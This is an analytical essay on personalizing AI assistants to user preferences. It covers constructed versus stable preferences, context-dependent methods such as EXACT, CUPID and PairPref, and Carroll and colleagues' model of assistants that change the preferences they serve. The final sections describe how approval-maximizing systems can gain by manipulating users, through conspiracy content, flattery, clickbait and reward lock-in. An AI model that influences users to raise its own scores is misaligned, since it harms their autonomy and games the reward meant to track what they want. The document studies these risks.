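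The theory tries to explain why owners demand more for an object than buyers will pay. It proposes that owners think first of reasons to keep the object, while buyers think first of reasons not to buy it. To test this, researchers had people list their thoughts, then scored the order from −1 (every reason for a low value came first) to 1 (every reason for a high value came first). Sellers averaged 0.62 and buyers 0.26. When the researchers told people to consider the reasons in the opposite order, the price gap shrank or disappeared, which is good evidence that the order helps cause the gap. An assistant that asks "Is this too long?" before showing two drafts may affect the user's choice in the same way.

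The political scientist John Zaller offered a different account. He proposed that people hold many considerations about an issue, some on each side, and answer from the few that come to mind when someone asks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this account to judgments of AI responses.

Suppose a user has ten considerations about whether to send the warmer of two drafts, six in favor and four against. If three come to mind at random and the majority wins, the user picks the warm draft 67% of the time. A user with a fixed weight of 0.7 on warmth would pick it equally often if the drafts differed by one point of warmth and nothing else. Now suppose the user has just read an article about insincere customer service, so that one of the considerations against warmth is certain to be among the three. The chance of picking the warm draft falls to 42%. The article would make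 no difference if the user had fixed weights and independent errors.

In this example, more thought produces more stable answers. If the user thinks of seven considerations instead of three, they pick the warm draft 83% of the time, and if they think of all ten, they always give the same answer. Passing influences should therefore most affect quick judgments, such as tapping one of two drafts.

### Four kinds of answer

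Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should identify what kind of answer they have before training on it. They distinguish four kinds and report finding all four among inconsistent ratings in an existing dataset.

| Kind of answer | Where it comes from | How to recognize it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | The same item gets very different answers at different times, and nothing in it gives a reason to care | Leave it out or give it less weight |
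| Constructed preference | The person builds an answer from whatever is salient | Equivalent wordings get different answers | Improve the way of asking and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The person is confused or inattentive, or the task is faulty | The order of the responses changes the answer, or an obvious failure gets a high score | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
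| Genuine preference | The person has a real value or taste, perhaps still a vague one | Answers hold over time and across wordings, fit with related answers and predict behavior | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

A better question can help someone whose answer depends on the wording but not someone who doesn't care, so the two cases call for different treatments. An ordinary noise model would treat both as erratic and give both small weights.

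The categories are harder to apply than they appear in the table. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that non-attitudes and constructed preferences overlap, and they separate them mainly by content. A greeting gives people little reason to have a preference, whereas a neutral reply to a controversial question could strike the same person as balanced one day and evasive the next. Researchers therefore have to judge what other people could reasonably care about.

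Repeating questions can also make a lasting preference look like no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that annotators who repeat their choices only about half the time probably have none, but the user from the previous section, who has a lasting weight of 0.7 on brevity, would repeat only 56% of their choices. To recognize a non-attitude, a developer has to repeat pairs that differ a lot on something the user might care about.

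### Consistent answers to a different question

None of these consistency checks can detect someone who reliably answers a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. If the developer meant something else, an annotator who always reads it as informative expresses a real preference, but not the intended one. That annotator will give the same answers next month and will pass a test that rewords the question but keeps the word "helpful".

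When Lichtenstein and Slovic's students set prices for bets, 70% of them never priced the safe bet in a pair above the risky one. Their prices were very consistent, but they seem to have been answering a question closer to "How much could I win?" than "What is this bet worth to me?" When the experimenter pointed out to one student that the odds of winning were poor, the student admitted thinking about the size of the prize instead.

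In personalization, a misunderstanding can look like a difference in taste. Suppose two users both want warm replies, but one reads "Which response is better?" as a question about accuracy. Their fitted profiles will differ, and the assistant will write coldly to a user who wanted warmth. More comparisons would only make the developer more confident in the wrong profile. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing people about how they understood the criteria, or running statistical tests for items that work differently in different groups. If the problem is the question, the developer should rewrite it instead of personalizing the model.

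### Do people have preferences before anyone asks?

The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that people often construct preferences but thinks much of the evidence shows only that people find it hard to judge absolute values and trade-offs, so they rely on whatever comparison is available. For example, someone who has always slept badly on soft pillows may still not know whether "medium" is firm enough. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on Simonson's paper, summarizes the further claims that researchers often choose methods that make construction effects as likely as possible, and that people have many inherent preferences, some of which are dormant until something brings them out.

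The classic experiments partly support Simonson. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately paired bets with nearly equal average payoffs, and a small influence can tip the choice between such bets. Ariely and colleagues' students disagreed widely about what a keyboard was worth, but almost all ranked it above the trackball. But Lichtenstein and Slovic's students didn't feel indifferent. They rated the strength of their preferences at 2.9 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, and just as high when they later reversed themselves as when they didn't.

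*Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), another reply to Simonson, points out that constructed preferences can be stable. Someone who always begins by asking "How long will this take to read?" may construct the same preference for brevity every time. The reply also describes the idea of an inherent preference as unclear, and recommends studying the conditions under which preferences become stable. I think that is the more useful question for a developer, who needs to know whether a user will give the same answer again more than whether the preference existed before the user was asked.

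Familiarity seems to be one of those conditions. Converse's respondents were far more stable on topics they had brought up themselves. But experience can make people consistent without revealing a preference they already had. Under Plott's hypothesis, practice brings choices closer to an underlying preference, whereas the bidders in the noise auctions converged on an arbitrary price. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, note that marketers similarly assume respondents know what they like when using conjoint analysis, which infers the value of product features from people's choices.

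Even a choice that depends on context carries information. Ghafouri and colleagues consider an annotator who picks one response over another in 75% of contexts. They agree that this is a measurable weak preference and that training on it can be reasonable, but they worry that irrelevant features, such as the order of the responses, could produce the same figure.

The figure is also useful only if the developer has sampled the right contexts. Suppose a user picks the brief draft 95% of the time when the question mentions saving time and 55% of the time when it doesn't. If half the questions mention it, the user picks the brief draft 75% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.1. A developer who always mentions saving time will estimate 2.9, and one who never does will estimate 0.2. Each of these two estimates correctly predicts the user's answers to that developer's question.

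### Everyday style and contested values

The construction view allows some judgments of AI responses to be more stable than others. Ghafouri and colleagues expect people to have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and less stable ones when they judge political neutrality, harmfulness or controversial advice. Converse found a similar pattern in politics, where answers about jobs and familiar social groups were more stable than answers about foreign policy.

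Most people have read enough long emails to know whether they like them, so their preferences about length should be fairly stable when the content is the same. Warmth is less clear-cut. It is a matter of style in a note to a colleague, but in a reply to someone who is grieving it involves a view about what kind of support people need, and Ghafouri and colleagues list emotional support among the value-laden judgments. Low stakes don't guarantee stability either, because a user may have no preference between two drafts that serve the purpose equally well.

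On this view, trade-offs should be the least stable part of a style profile. A user may reliably prefer shorter drafts to longer ones and warmer drafts to colder ones, yet change their mind between a short, cold draft and a long, warm one when the question changes. A developer could test this by having users compare such pairs and, some days later, score each draft separately. If users as a group are evenly split between the two drafts, about as many should switch to the warm draft as to the short one if their preferences are fixed weights with random error, whereas most should switch in the same direction if their preferences are constructed when they are asked.

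## The view that preferences are stable only within a context

A user may want code with no explanation and long replies about a difficult parent, and want exactly the same next year. On the context-bound view, this user has two stable preferences, and predicting the next choice requires knowing which situation the user is in. The weights in the reward formula then depend on the context $c$:

$$r_u(x,y,c) = \sum_k w_k(c) \, r_k(x,y)$$

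On this view, the developer estimates a mapping that gives a list of numbers for each situation, instead of one list for all of them. The mapping still has to stay stable over time, so this view keeps more of the lasting profile than it may seem to.

Personality psychologists had a similar debate. They found that people who are friendlier than others in one situation often aren't in another, and many responded by averaging behavior over situations. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) compares this to studying only the climate and ignoring the weather. Mischel and Shoda argue that people have stable patterns of the form "if A, then she does X, but if B, then she does Y".

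Mischel and Shoda's evidence comes from a summer camp, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. The researchers measured how verbally aggressive each child was, relative to the other children, in five situations, such as when a peer teased the child or an adult gave praise. They did this twice, using separate sets of occasions. If a child's variation across situations were only noise, the two patterns should on average be uncorrelated. For the two children they use as examples, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.49.

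### What averaging costs

Suppose a user's weight on brevity is +1 for code, which makes up 70% of their prompts, and −1 for personal advice, which makes up the other 30%. The average weight is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. A logistic regression fitted to all the choices together would give a weight of about 0.37, because it matches the average choice probability, not the average weight.

A weight of 0.4 steers every advice reply the wrong way. If two drafts differ by one point of brevity and the base model is equally likely to write either, the decoder writes the shorter one 60% of the time at $\beta = 1$. It would do so 27% of the time with the correct weight and 50% of the time with no profile, so for advice the user would be better off without personalization.

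The average squared error from using one weight for both contexts is 0.7 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 1.4² = 0.84, however many comparisons the developer collects. Random error adds about 0.21 after 20 comparisons and almost nothing after 2,000. With separate weights for code and advice, the total error is about 0.51 after 20 comparisons and 0.005 after 2,000. The example is deliberately extreme. If the weights were 1 and 0.5, one average would at least steer both kinds of reply in the right direction.

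*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for judgments that come from several groups of people. If any of the groups might have judged a given prompt, a single Bradley-Terry model has a minimum error that even a very flexible reward function can't remove. For a single user, a context that the prompt doesn't reveal corresponds to the unknown group.

Shen and colleagues fit several reward functions at once, along with a network that weights each one based on the prompt. Suppose one function gives short drafts a 73% chance of winning and another gives them 27%. If the network assigns weights of 90% and 10% for a code prompt, the predicted chance is 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27, or about 68%. To adapt the network, they give it extra context, such as a user's instructions, and raise the weights of the functions that best predicted the actual choices. This produces a working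 mapping from situations to weights, but it doesn't show that individuals have context-bound preferences. The first stage of training uses comparisons pooled from many people, so a reward function that dominates on code prompts may only reflect the preferences of the people who judged the code.

### Looking up the most similar past prompt

The method EXACT applies the context-bound view to a single user's history. Yu and colleagues start from 42 attributes, modeled on those in Drift. These cover style (concise, vivid), tone (empathetic, direct), expertise (code, analytic) and values (collectivist, eco-friendly), and include a few that hardly anyone would request, such as "sycophant" and "conspiracy".

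For each past comparison, EXACT looks for the three attributes that best explain the choice. It scores a set of attributes $A$ by adding their names to the prompt and calculating

$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x, A) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x, A)$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\pi$ the base model's probability. The score is high if the added words make the base model much more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one.

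There are 11,480 possible sets of three attributes, so EXACT builds one greedily. It starts with the best single attribute, then twice adds the one that raises the score most, which takes only 123 evaluations. Suppose "concise" raises the score by 2.0, "direct" by 1.8 and "formal" by 0.9. Once "concise" is in the set, "direct" may add only 0.3, because both make responses shorter, so EXACT picks "formal" second. On summarization data, the greedy sets reached 90% to 97% of the best possible score.

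When a new prompt arrives, a small embedding model converts it into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. EXACT finds the past prompt with the closest list and adds that prompt's three attributes to the new prompt, in a line such as "Attributes: Direct, Concise, Analytic". The base model then responds as usual. EXACT doesn't adjust token scores or use weights, so the profile is a lookup table from past prompts to attributes.

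Yu and colleagues tested how often each method favored the response that a person had chosen. They used PRISM and a dataset in which annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts.

| Data | Base model | Past choices added to the prompt | Drift | Separate reward model per user | EXACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2% | 59.0% | 54.8% | 66.6% |
| PRISM | Gemma 2 9B | 59.3% | 61.3% | 58.9% | 65.9% |
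| PRISM | Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.8% | 56.2% | 49.6% | 66.4% |
| Reddit summaries | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5% | 58.7% | 54.2% | 65.1% |
| Reddit summaries | Gemma 2 9B | 63.6% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 66.0% |
| Reddit summaries | Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.0% | 55.6% | 60.8% | 60.3% |

EXACT came first in five of the six rows. When Gemini 3 Flash judged new summaries against each person's past choices, it picked EXACT's output over the base model's 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 66% to 69% for Drift.

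The tests were small, though. Each run used ten people, and on PRISM each person had only about four test comparisons, or about 40 per run. One different choice moves a run's accuracy by about 2.5 points, so it's surprising that the reported standard deviations for EXACT are all below one point, even though the runs sampled different people.

The most relevant result for the context-bound view comes from comparing EXACT with a version that used the same attributes for every prompt. On the Reddit data, choosing attributes by looking up the nearest prompt raised accuracy from 54%–57% to 61%–66%. But the fixed version used whichever set of attributes scored highest on the training data. If that score came from a single comparison, as seems likely, the fixed set was a poor summary of the person's overall preferences, and the gain is only weak evidence that the lookup would beat a well-estimated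 profile.

Yu and colleagues also offer a theorem in support of the lookup. It assumes that prompts fall into topics, that each prompt's embedding equals its topic's center plus some noise, and that the distances between centers are much larger than the noise. Averaging over all topics then gives a persistent error, as in the brevity example, while averaging within the right topic doesn't. However, the theorem is about the embeddings of prompts, not users' preferences. Applying it to preferences requires assuming that a user wants the same thing throughout a topic, which is the claim in dispute. The theorem also applies to averages over all past prompts on a topic, whereas EXACT relies on a single past prompt.

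### Inferring a context's preference from conversations

Users often reveal preferences by asking for changes rather than by comparing drafts. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025; not the Kim and Lee who developed Drift) tested whether language models can learn context-bound preferences from conversations containing such requests. In one example, a researcher wants a paper to focus on classical methods when working with Dr. Chen, and to embrace computational ones when working with Dr. Park.

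The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet create 252 personas. Each persona had eight context factors, such as people, places or tools, with a preference attached to each. Two of the factors had opposite preferences. The model then planned a series of linked work sessions for each persona. In every session, one model played the user and another the assistant. The simulated user's first message named the context factor but not the preference. The user then scored each reply from 1 to 10 and hinted at what was wrong until a reply earned a 10.

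Each series yielded three test cases, 756 in total. Each case had eight past sessions and a new request. In consistent cases, at least one past session shared the new request's context and preference. Contrastive cases also included a session from another context with the opposite preference. Changing cases included an earlier session where the user held the opposite preference in the same context. Human annotators checked that the conversations revealed the preferences, and the researchers revised about 9% of the cases.

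None of the ten models did well at stating the preference that applied to the new request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, but it recovered only 65% of the components of the right preference, and only 49% of what it inferred was correct. When the models were given only the sessions that shared the new request's preference, their F1 scores, which combine these two measures, rose by 18 to 30 points. When they were given the preference itself, nine of the ten scored above 8.6 out of 10 for writing a suitable response. Most of the difficulty was therefore in finding the relevant sessions and working out what the user had wanted in them.

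Kim and colleagues also read 50 of the worst answers from each of two models. DeepSeek-R1 took the preference from the wrong context in 86% of its 50. Llama 3.1 405B did so in 40%, and in another 50% it repeated something obvious from the request instead of using the history. The remaining answers were too vague or had no basis in the conversations.

Surprisingly, most models did best on the cases where the user's preference changed. The relevant sessions tend to come last in those histories, and the models relied heavily on recent sessions. Relying on recent sessions works when a user has changed their mind, but not when they alternate between Dr. Chen and Dr. Park.

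The models in this test are now old, and newer ones may well do better. CUPID also has the same limitation as the tests with artificial raters, because its simulated users were designed to have preferences that depend on context.

### What counts as a context

EXACT treats prompts with similar meanings as belonging to the same context, but similar prompts can come from different contexts. Requests for help with a paper can read almost identically whether the coauthor is Dr. Chen or Dr. Park. According to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), the same user may also want different responses when casually exploring a topic and when making a critical decision. A question about mortgage rates could come from either situation.

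*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested this problem directly with 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and the same request, word for word, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one situation the user has plenty of credit, and in the other only enough for the self-serve urn. A classifier given only the preference and the request predicted that the preference should be used in both situations in 99.4% of pairs. EXACT's lookup would also return the same attributes for both situations, unless the developer embedded the earlier conversation along with the request.

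Current models often fail even when given the whole situation. When choosing among four prepared replies, Claude Opus 5 got both situations right in 66% of pairs and GPT-6 Astra in 58%. When they wrote their own replies, these rates fell to 9% and 18%, mostly because the models followed the preference in both situations. In the coffee example, Claude told the user to skip the urn and find another shop. The exact percentages should be read with some caution because GPT-5.5 wrote the situations and another model graded the written replies.

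The coffee example also shows that a different choice doesn't require different weights, since the user likes hand-poured coffee as much as ever but can't afford it. Someone who believes in lasting profiles could explain many context effects without a change in taste, as Stigler and Becker did with music. A user who wants short code and long advice may value being able to act on the answer, which takes more words for a family problem than for a sorting function. The two views could predict the same choices if the list of attributes were complete enough, but a developer with a short list has to let the weights vary.

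If every prompt counts as its own context, the view fits any series of choices but predicts none of them. Mischel and Shoda avoided this problem by deciding on the situations before looking for patterns. They asked children and staff at a camp to describe other campers and noted the conditions that came up, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The conditions differed mainly in whether an interaction was positive or negative and whether it involved an adult or a peer. Unlike places such as the dining hall, these features applied all over the camp. For an assistant, "the user is upset" or "the user will forward this to a manager" may be more useful contexts than "email".

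A context effect can also be the same for everyone. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, had GPT-4o infer the reasons behind 18,319 choices between chatbot responses. For computing questions, the reasons were mostly accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness, and almost never humor. For the arts and humanities, engagement, originality and humor mattered more. Developers can build such shared patterns into the base model. Mapping contexts to preferences for an individual user is useful only where that user departs from the shared patterns, which is why Mischel and Shoda measured each child relative to the others.

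### Telling a context shift from noise

Dividing a history into contexts leaves little data for each one. With 20 comparisons spread evenly over ten contexts, each weight is estimated from two choices, and the estimate of a true weight of 1 has a standard error of about 1.6. EXACT uses even less data, relying on one past choice at a time. The user in the brevity example goes against their own preference 27% of the time, so even a past prompt from the right context will often suggest the wrong attributes. A longer history provides closer matches but doesn't reduce this error, because EXACT still uses only one of them. Averaging over several similar prompts would reduce it, but could mix contexts again.

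With so few choices, noise can easily look like a context shift. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, an annotator preferred a longer summary of a post about a relationship and a shorter summary of a post about a father's visit. But the rejected short summary left out most of the story, and the rejected long one included a remark about going for a drink. Someone who wanted just the main facts could have made both choices. In another example, a user who requested a poem about a white cat preferred a reply that asked what kind of poem, but on the subject of eating meat preferred information to a follow-up question. (The paper seems to have swapped its dataset labels. It attributes the poem to the Reddit data, but the user's ID has the form that PRISM uses in its public copy, *prism alignment*.)

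Two choices like these are weak evidence, as with the March and June drafts. Even if a user's weights in the two contexts were +1 and −1, the chance of choosing a short draft for code and a long one for advice would be 53%, only about twice the 24% chance under a single weight of 0.4. The evidence is weaker still if the researcher searched through a history for a contradiction, since almost every history contains one. Five such pairs in a row, chosen in advance, would favor a context shift by more than 50 to one. Smaller shifts take far more data to detect. To distinguish weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a developer would need about 94 comparisons in each context just to make the expected gap in choices twice its standard error.

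The attributes that EXACT selects don't show whether preferences change with context either. For one annotator, half the test prompts matched a past prompt with the attributes "creative", "vivid" and "exclamatory", and the other half matched one with "humor", "easy" and "old-fashioned". Yu and colleagues interpret this as two modes of preference within one person. But EXACT assigns three attributes to every choice, even a random one. There are 11,480 possible sets, so two choices will rarely produce the same one.

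PRISM allows a better check because it includes cases where one person judged several pairs of responses to the same prompt. If context matters, attributes inferred from the same prompt should agree more than those inferred from different prompts. EXACT currently keeps only the highest-scoring set for each prompt and discards the rest.

Two further comparisons would help explain EXACT's results. One would replace the most similar past prompt with a random one from the same user's history. If accuracy stayed the same, the benefit wouldn't come from similarity between prompts. The other would use the most similar prompt from a different user's history. If that worked equally well, EXACT would have learned what people in general want for that kind of request, not what this user wants.

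## The view that the assistant helps form the preferences it serves

The views so far differ about where a user's preferences come from, but on each of them the developer's main task is to measure those preferences well. If the assistant also changes the preferences, measuring them isn't enough, because a developer could know exactly what the user wants today and what they wanted before using the assistant, and still not know which to serve.

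Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem through the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and help her order fast food. More information about Alice's tastes wouldn't settle which request the assistant should follow. The case is harder if the assistant has been soothing her worries because that kept her satisfied, and she is now content with a diet that would once have horrified her.

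### A model in which preferences can change

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, usually starts from a Markov decision process. This consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add the user's cognitive state, $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how the user judges the assistant's actions, including beliefs and moods as well as tastes. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

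$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of world states, $\Theta$ is the set of the user's cognitive states, and $A$ is the set of the assistant's actions. $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ moves the world from $s$ to $s'$ and the user from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, so the assistant can change the user as well as the world. $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ is the score that a user in state $\theta$ gives to moving from $s$ to $s'$ through action $a$.

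This looks like the context-bound view, where the weights also depend on the situation, but here a user in one state can score steps that happen in another. For example, a sober person can have firm opinions about what an assistant should do when they are drunk, and their drunk self may disagree. Treating $\theta$ as just another context would either count only the user's opinion at the moment of each step, which ignores this disagreement, or leave open whose opinion to use.

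A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is optimal for $\theta$ if it gives the highest expected total of $R_\theta$ over the whole interaction, including periods when the user is no longer in $\theta$. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal for every cognitive state the user could reach. The developer then has to decide which states' scores count, and even complete data about the user would not determine the answer.

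### Why maximizing approval can favor influence

Bob, the man who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would if he already believed them, is in exactly this situation. At each step the assistant either shows him such content, which makes him a believer or keeps him one, or does nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. His scores are:

| Bob's state | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
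|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the assistant maximizes Bob's total approval over $H$ steps, as he gives it at each step. Doing nothing scores $10H$. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout scores $-100$ at the first step, while he still objects, and 100 at each later step, for a total of $100H - 200$. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but influencing Bob scores higher over three (100 to 30) and over ten (800 to 100).

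A stronger objection from Bob would only delay this. If he scored the first step at −10,000, influencing him would still give a higher total score from the 113th step onward. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a class of models with two cognitive states, predictable transitions and no return to the original state. In these models, a long enough horizon always makes influence optimal if the user's long-run average approval can be higher after the change than without it.

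One reply is that natural Bob should scale up his objection to match how long he would spend as a believer. But then influenced Bob could scale up his enthusiasm too, and neither would have a reason to stop. Another reply is that Bob is better off as a believer if the numbers are right. This assumes that satisfaction adds up over time, and that 100 points from influenced Bob mean the same as 100 from natural Bob.

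Carroll and colleagues give another example that makes these assumptions look worse. In one state the user scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and in the other at 25 and 20. One could read this as a user who prefers plain replies (inaction) to flattering ones (influence) in both states, but who scores everything higher after being flattered. Ten plain replies earn 50 points. Nine flattering replies followed by a plain one earn 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, although the user would have preferred a plain reply every time.

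Pairwise comparisons offer some protection here because they measure only the difference between two responses. Plain beats flattering by 5 points in either mood, so a profile fitted to comparisons would steer the assistant toward plain replies. Star ratings would pick up the 20 extra points. But because comparisons measure only differences, a developer can't use them to learn whether the user is happier before or after a change, which anyone who wants to add up approval over time needs to know.

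### Eight answers to whose judgment counts

Momentary approval is one of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. Several of them have the form $\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ and differ only in which $\theta$ they use to score each step. The table assumes that Bob starts in his natural state.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Best policy for Bob | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
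| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Influence him, if there are at least three steps | It pays to move the user into a state that gives higher scores |
| Final reward | The user's at the end, about everything that happened | Influence him, even in one step | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Do nothing | It entrenches the starting view and can leave the later user miserable |
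| Natural-shifts reward | The user's as it would have been at each moment without the assistant | Do nothing | The user can't improve on that path, and harmful influence can still be optimal |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, but the assistant may not change how preferences develop | Do nothing | Often almost no other action is allowed |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, about the next step only | Do nothing | It ignores later harm and keeps an influenced user influenced |
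| Privileged reward | That of one state which the designer considers correct | Depends on the state chosen | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every state the user could reach, each with a veto | Do nothing | Often only inaction passes |

Final reward does even worse than real-time reward in Bob's case. If the assistant influences him, Bob at the end scores that influence at 100, whereas natural Bob scores inaction at only 10. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary training on annotators' judgments resembles final reward if each token counts as a step. The annotator judges a response after reading all of it, so persuasion along the way, such as flattery or an authoritative tone, can improve the rating.

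An assistant that ignores its effects on the user's preferences can go wrong, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it and score every further step at −10. Under initial, natural-shifts and myopic reward, the assistant does better by pushing him into poetry, because the scores come from a Derek who still has the ambition. Under real-time reward, which did badly in Bob's case, the assistant leaves Derek alone.

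Myopic reward also encourages clickbait, which users enjoy for a moment but which lowers their trust in later recommendations. An assistant will choose it if it considers only the next step. Lengthening the horizon can remove this kind of influence but make others possible, such as building a habit that takes weeks to form.

Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right state, but the scores alone may not identify it. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energized she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with the nudge in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would side with energized Diana but not with influenced Bob, and no formula that uses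 only the scores can do both.

ParetoUD, where UD stands for unambiguous desirability, tries to avoid taking sides. A policy $\pi$ passes only if every reachable state expects to score it at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

Among the policies that pass, the assistant chooses one that it can't improve for one state without making it worse for another. This allows some influence. Taylor, for instance, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the assistant could talk Taylor into either. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both prefer either career to remaining stuck, so both policies pass. For Bob and Diana, however, one self always objects, so only inaction passes, even though a personal trainer has to nudge people to be much use.

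### Why retraining may not undo lock-in

Initial reward seemed safe for Bob because he started in his natural state. If the developer first measures his preferences after he has come to believe in conspiracy theories, the best policy under this reward is to keep showing them to him. If he later loses interest, the reward still favors winning him back, because it is based on the preferences he had when the developer measured them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

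Measuring Bob's preferences again may not correct the profile, because influenced Bob will honestly say that he wants more of the same. Suppose that he has a 5% chance of returning to his natural state at each step, and that the assistant influences him again at the next step. A developer who retrains on a random date will find Bob in his natural state only about one time in 20. The other 19 times, the new data will confirm the old profile.

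An assistant can lock in a user's preferences without persuading them of anything. Carroll and colleagues also consider a cooking game in which a robot helps a player who likes delivering soup and has no interest in handling onions. Doing a task makes the player like it more. A robot that serves the player's initial taste has an incentive to stop them from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when doing so would raise the score, because they might start to enjoy it. A writing assistant could have a similar effect by never showing a style that the user hasn't already chosen.

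Retraining should still help when preferences change for reasons the assistant doesn't counteract, such as a new job. It is least useful where the assistant caused the preference and keeps reinforcing it.

### Influence from one reply at a time

Personalized decoding creates less incentive to plan how to influence the user than maximizing approval over a year does. The steering rule compares possible replies to the current prompt with one another. Mudgal and colleagues' method accounts for the rest of the reply, but not for how the reply will change what the user wants next month. If the developer keeps the profile up to date, the method is close to using myopic reward, under which the assistant leaves natural Bob alone.

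But Carroll and colleagues define influence by its effects, so it does not require planning. A policy influences the user if the user's preferences develop differently under it than they would under inaction. A decoder can do this just by choosing what the user reads and then learning from the reaction.

Suppose that every reply is either warm or brisk, that the two versions differ by one point of warmth and are otherwise equal, and that the user's weight on warmth starts at 0.1, so they barely care. At $\beta = 0.25$, the decoder writes the warm version 60% of the time. Suppose also that people come to like what they are used to. After each warm reply the weight moves a tenth of the way toward 1, and after each brisk one a tenth of the way toward −1. If $w$ is the weight, it stops moving on average when

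$$w = 2\,\sigma(w/\beta) - 1$$

Leaving aside chance variation, the weight rises to about 0.5 after 20 replies and settles near 0.96, where the decoder writes the warm version 98% of the time. This would happen even if the developer estimated the weight perfectly after every reply, and even though no part of the system takes later replies into account. A few brisk replies at the start could have led the same user to settle near −0.96, much as an arbitrary starting price affected how much the students in Ariely and colleagues' study wanted to be paid to listen to a noise.

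Gentler steering avoids this. In the example, the weight fades back toward zero for any $\beta$ above 0.5. Below 0.5, the slight leaning lasts, and the weight settles higher the lower $\beta$ is, near 0.33 at $\beta = 0.48$ and near 0.71 at $\beta = 0.4$. Experiments that follow users over months would be needed to learn whether real users' tastes move like this, and how fast.

Developers can also bring back a long horizon without meaning to. In 2016 YouTube's system chose each video by predicting how long the user would watch during the whole session. A decoder could likewise choose each reply by predicting which one would make the user most likely to keep subscribing. The developer would then see who stays, retrain the predictor and deploy it again. Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle amounts to policy iteration, a standard reinforcement-learning method that alternates between estimating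 how well the current policy does in the long run and switching to the actions that look best. If the estimates are good enough, the cycle ends up with the policy a long-term planner would choose. Real estimates may be too poor for this, since users and products keep changing.

Defining influence by comparison with inaction also requires deciding what counts as inaction for a writing assistant. It could be no reply, the base model's unsteered reply, or whatever the user would have written or read otherwise. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and concede that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. In the warmth example, the unsteered model leaves the user indifferent between the two versions because it writes them equally often. If the base model were already warm, it would make everyone's taste warmer, and comparing the decoder with that model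 would not show this effect.

### Which preferences have authority

Suppose a user liked brisk replies in March but, after six months with a warm assistant, likes warm ones. The argument for serving the current preference is that the user has to read the reply today, and it would be presumptuous to overrule them for the sake of who they used to be. This seems right to most people for the tone of an email, at least if the influence was accidental. As a general rule, though, it implies that an assistant does nothing wrong when it succeeds in changing its users' preferences.

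Earlier preferences deserve more weight when the person foresaw the change. Alice asked the assistant to refuse her later requests because she expected to make them. People sometimes ask friends to hold them to a rule for the same reason. But a user who chose a few brisk drafts in March expressed no view about September, so a developer who keeps serving the March profile assumes a commitment the user never made.

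Many philosophers would rather defer to the preferences that a person endorses on reflection. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they judge it afterward. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes one of Sunstein's examples, in which Mary is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited cover and prefers it. If the default had been a different plan, she would have preferred that one. She would approve of either nudge afterward, so her later judgment can't help anyone choose between them.

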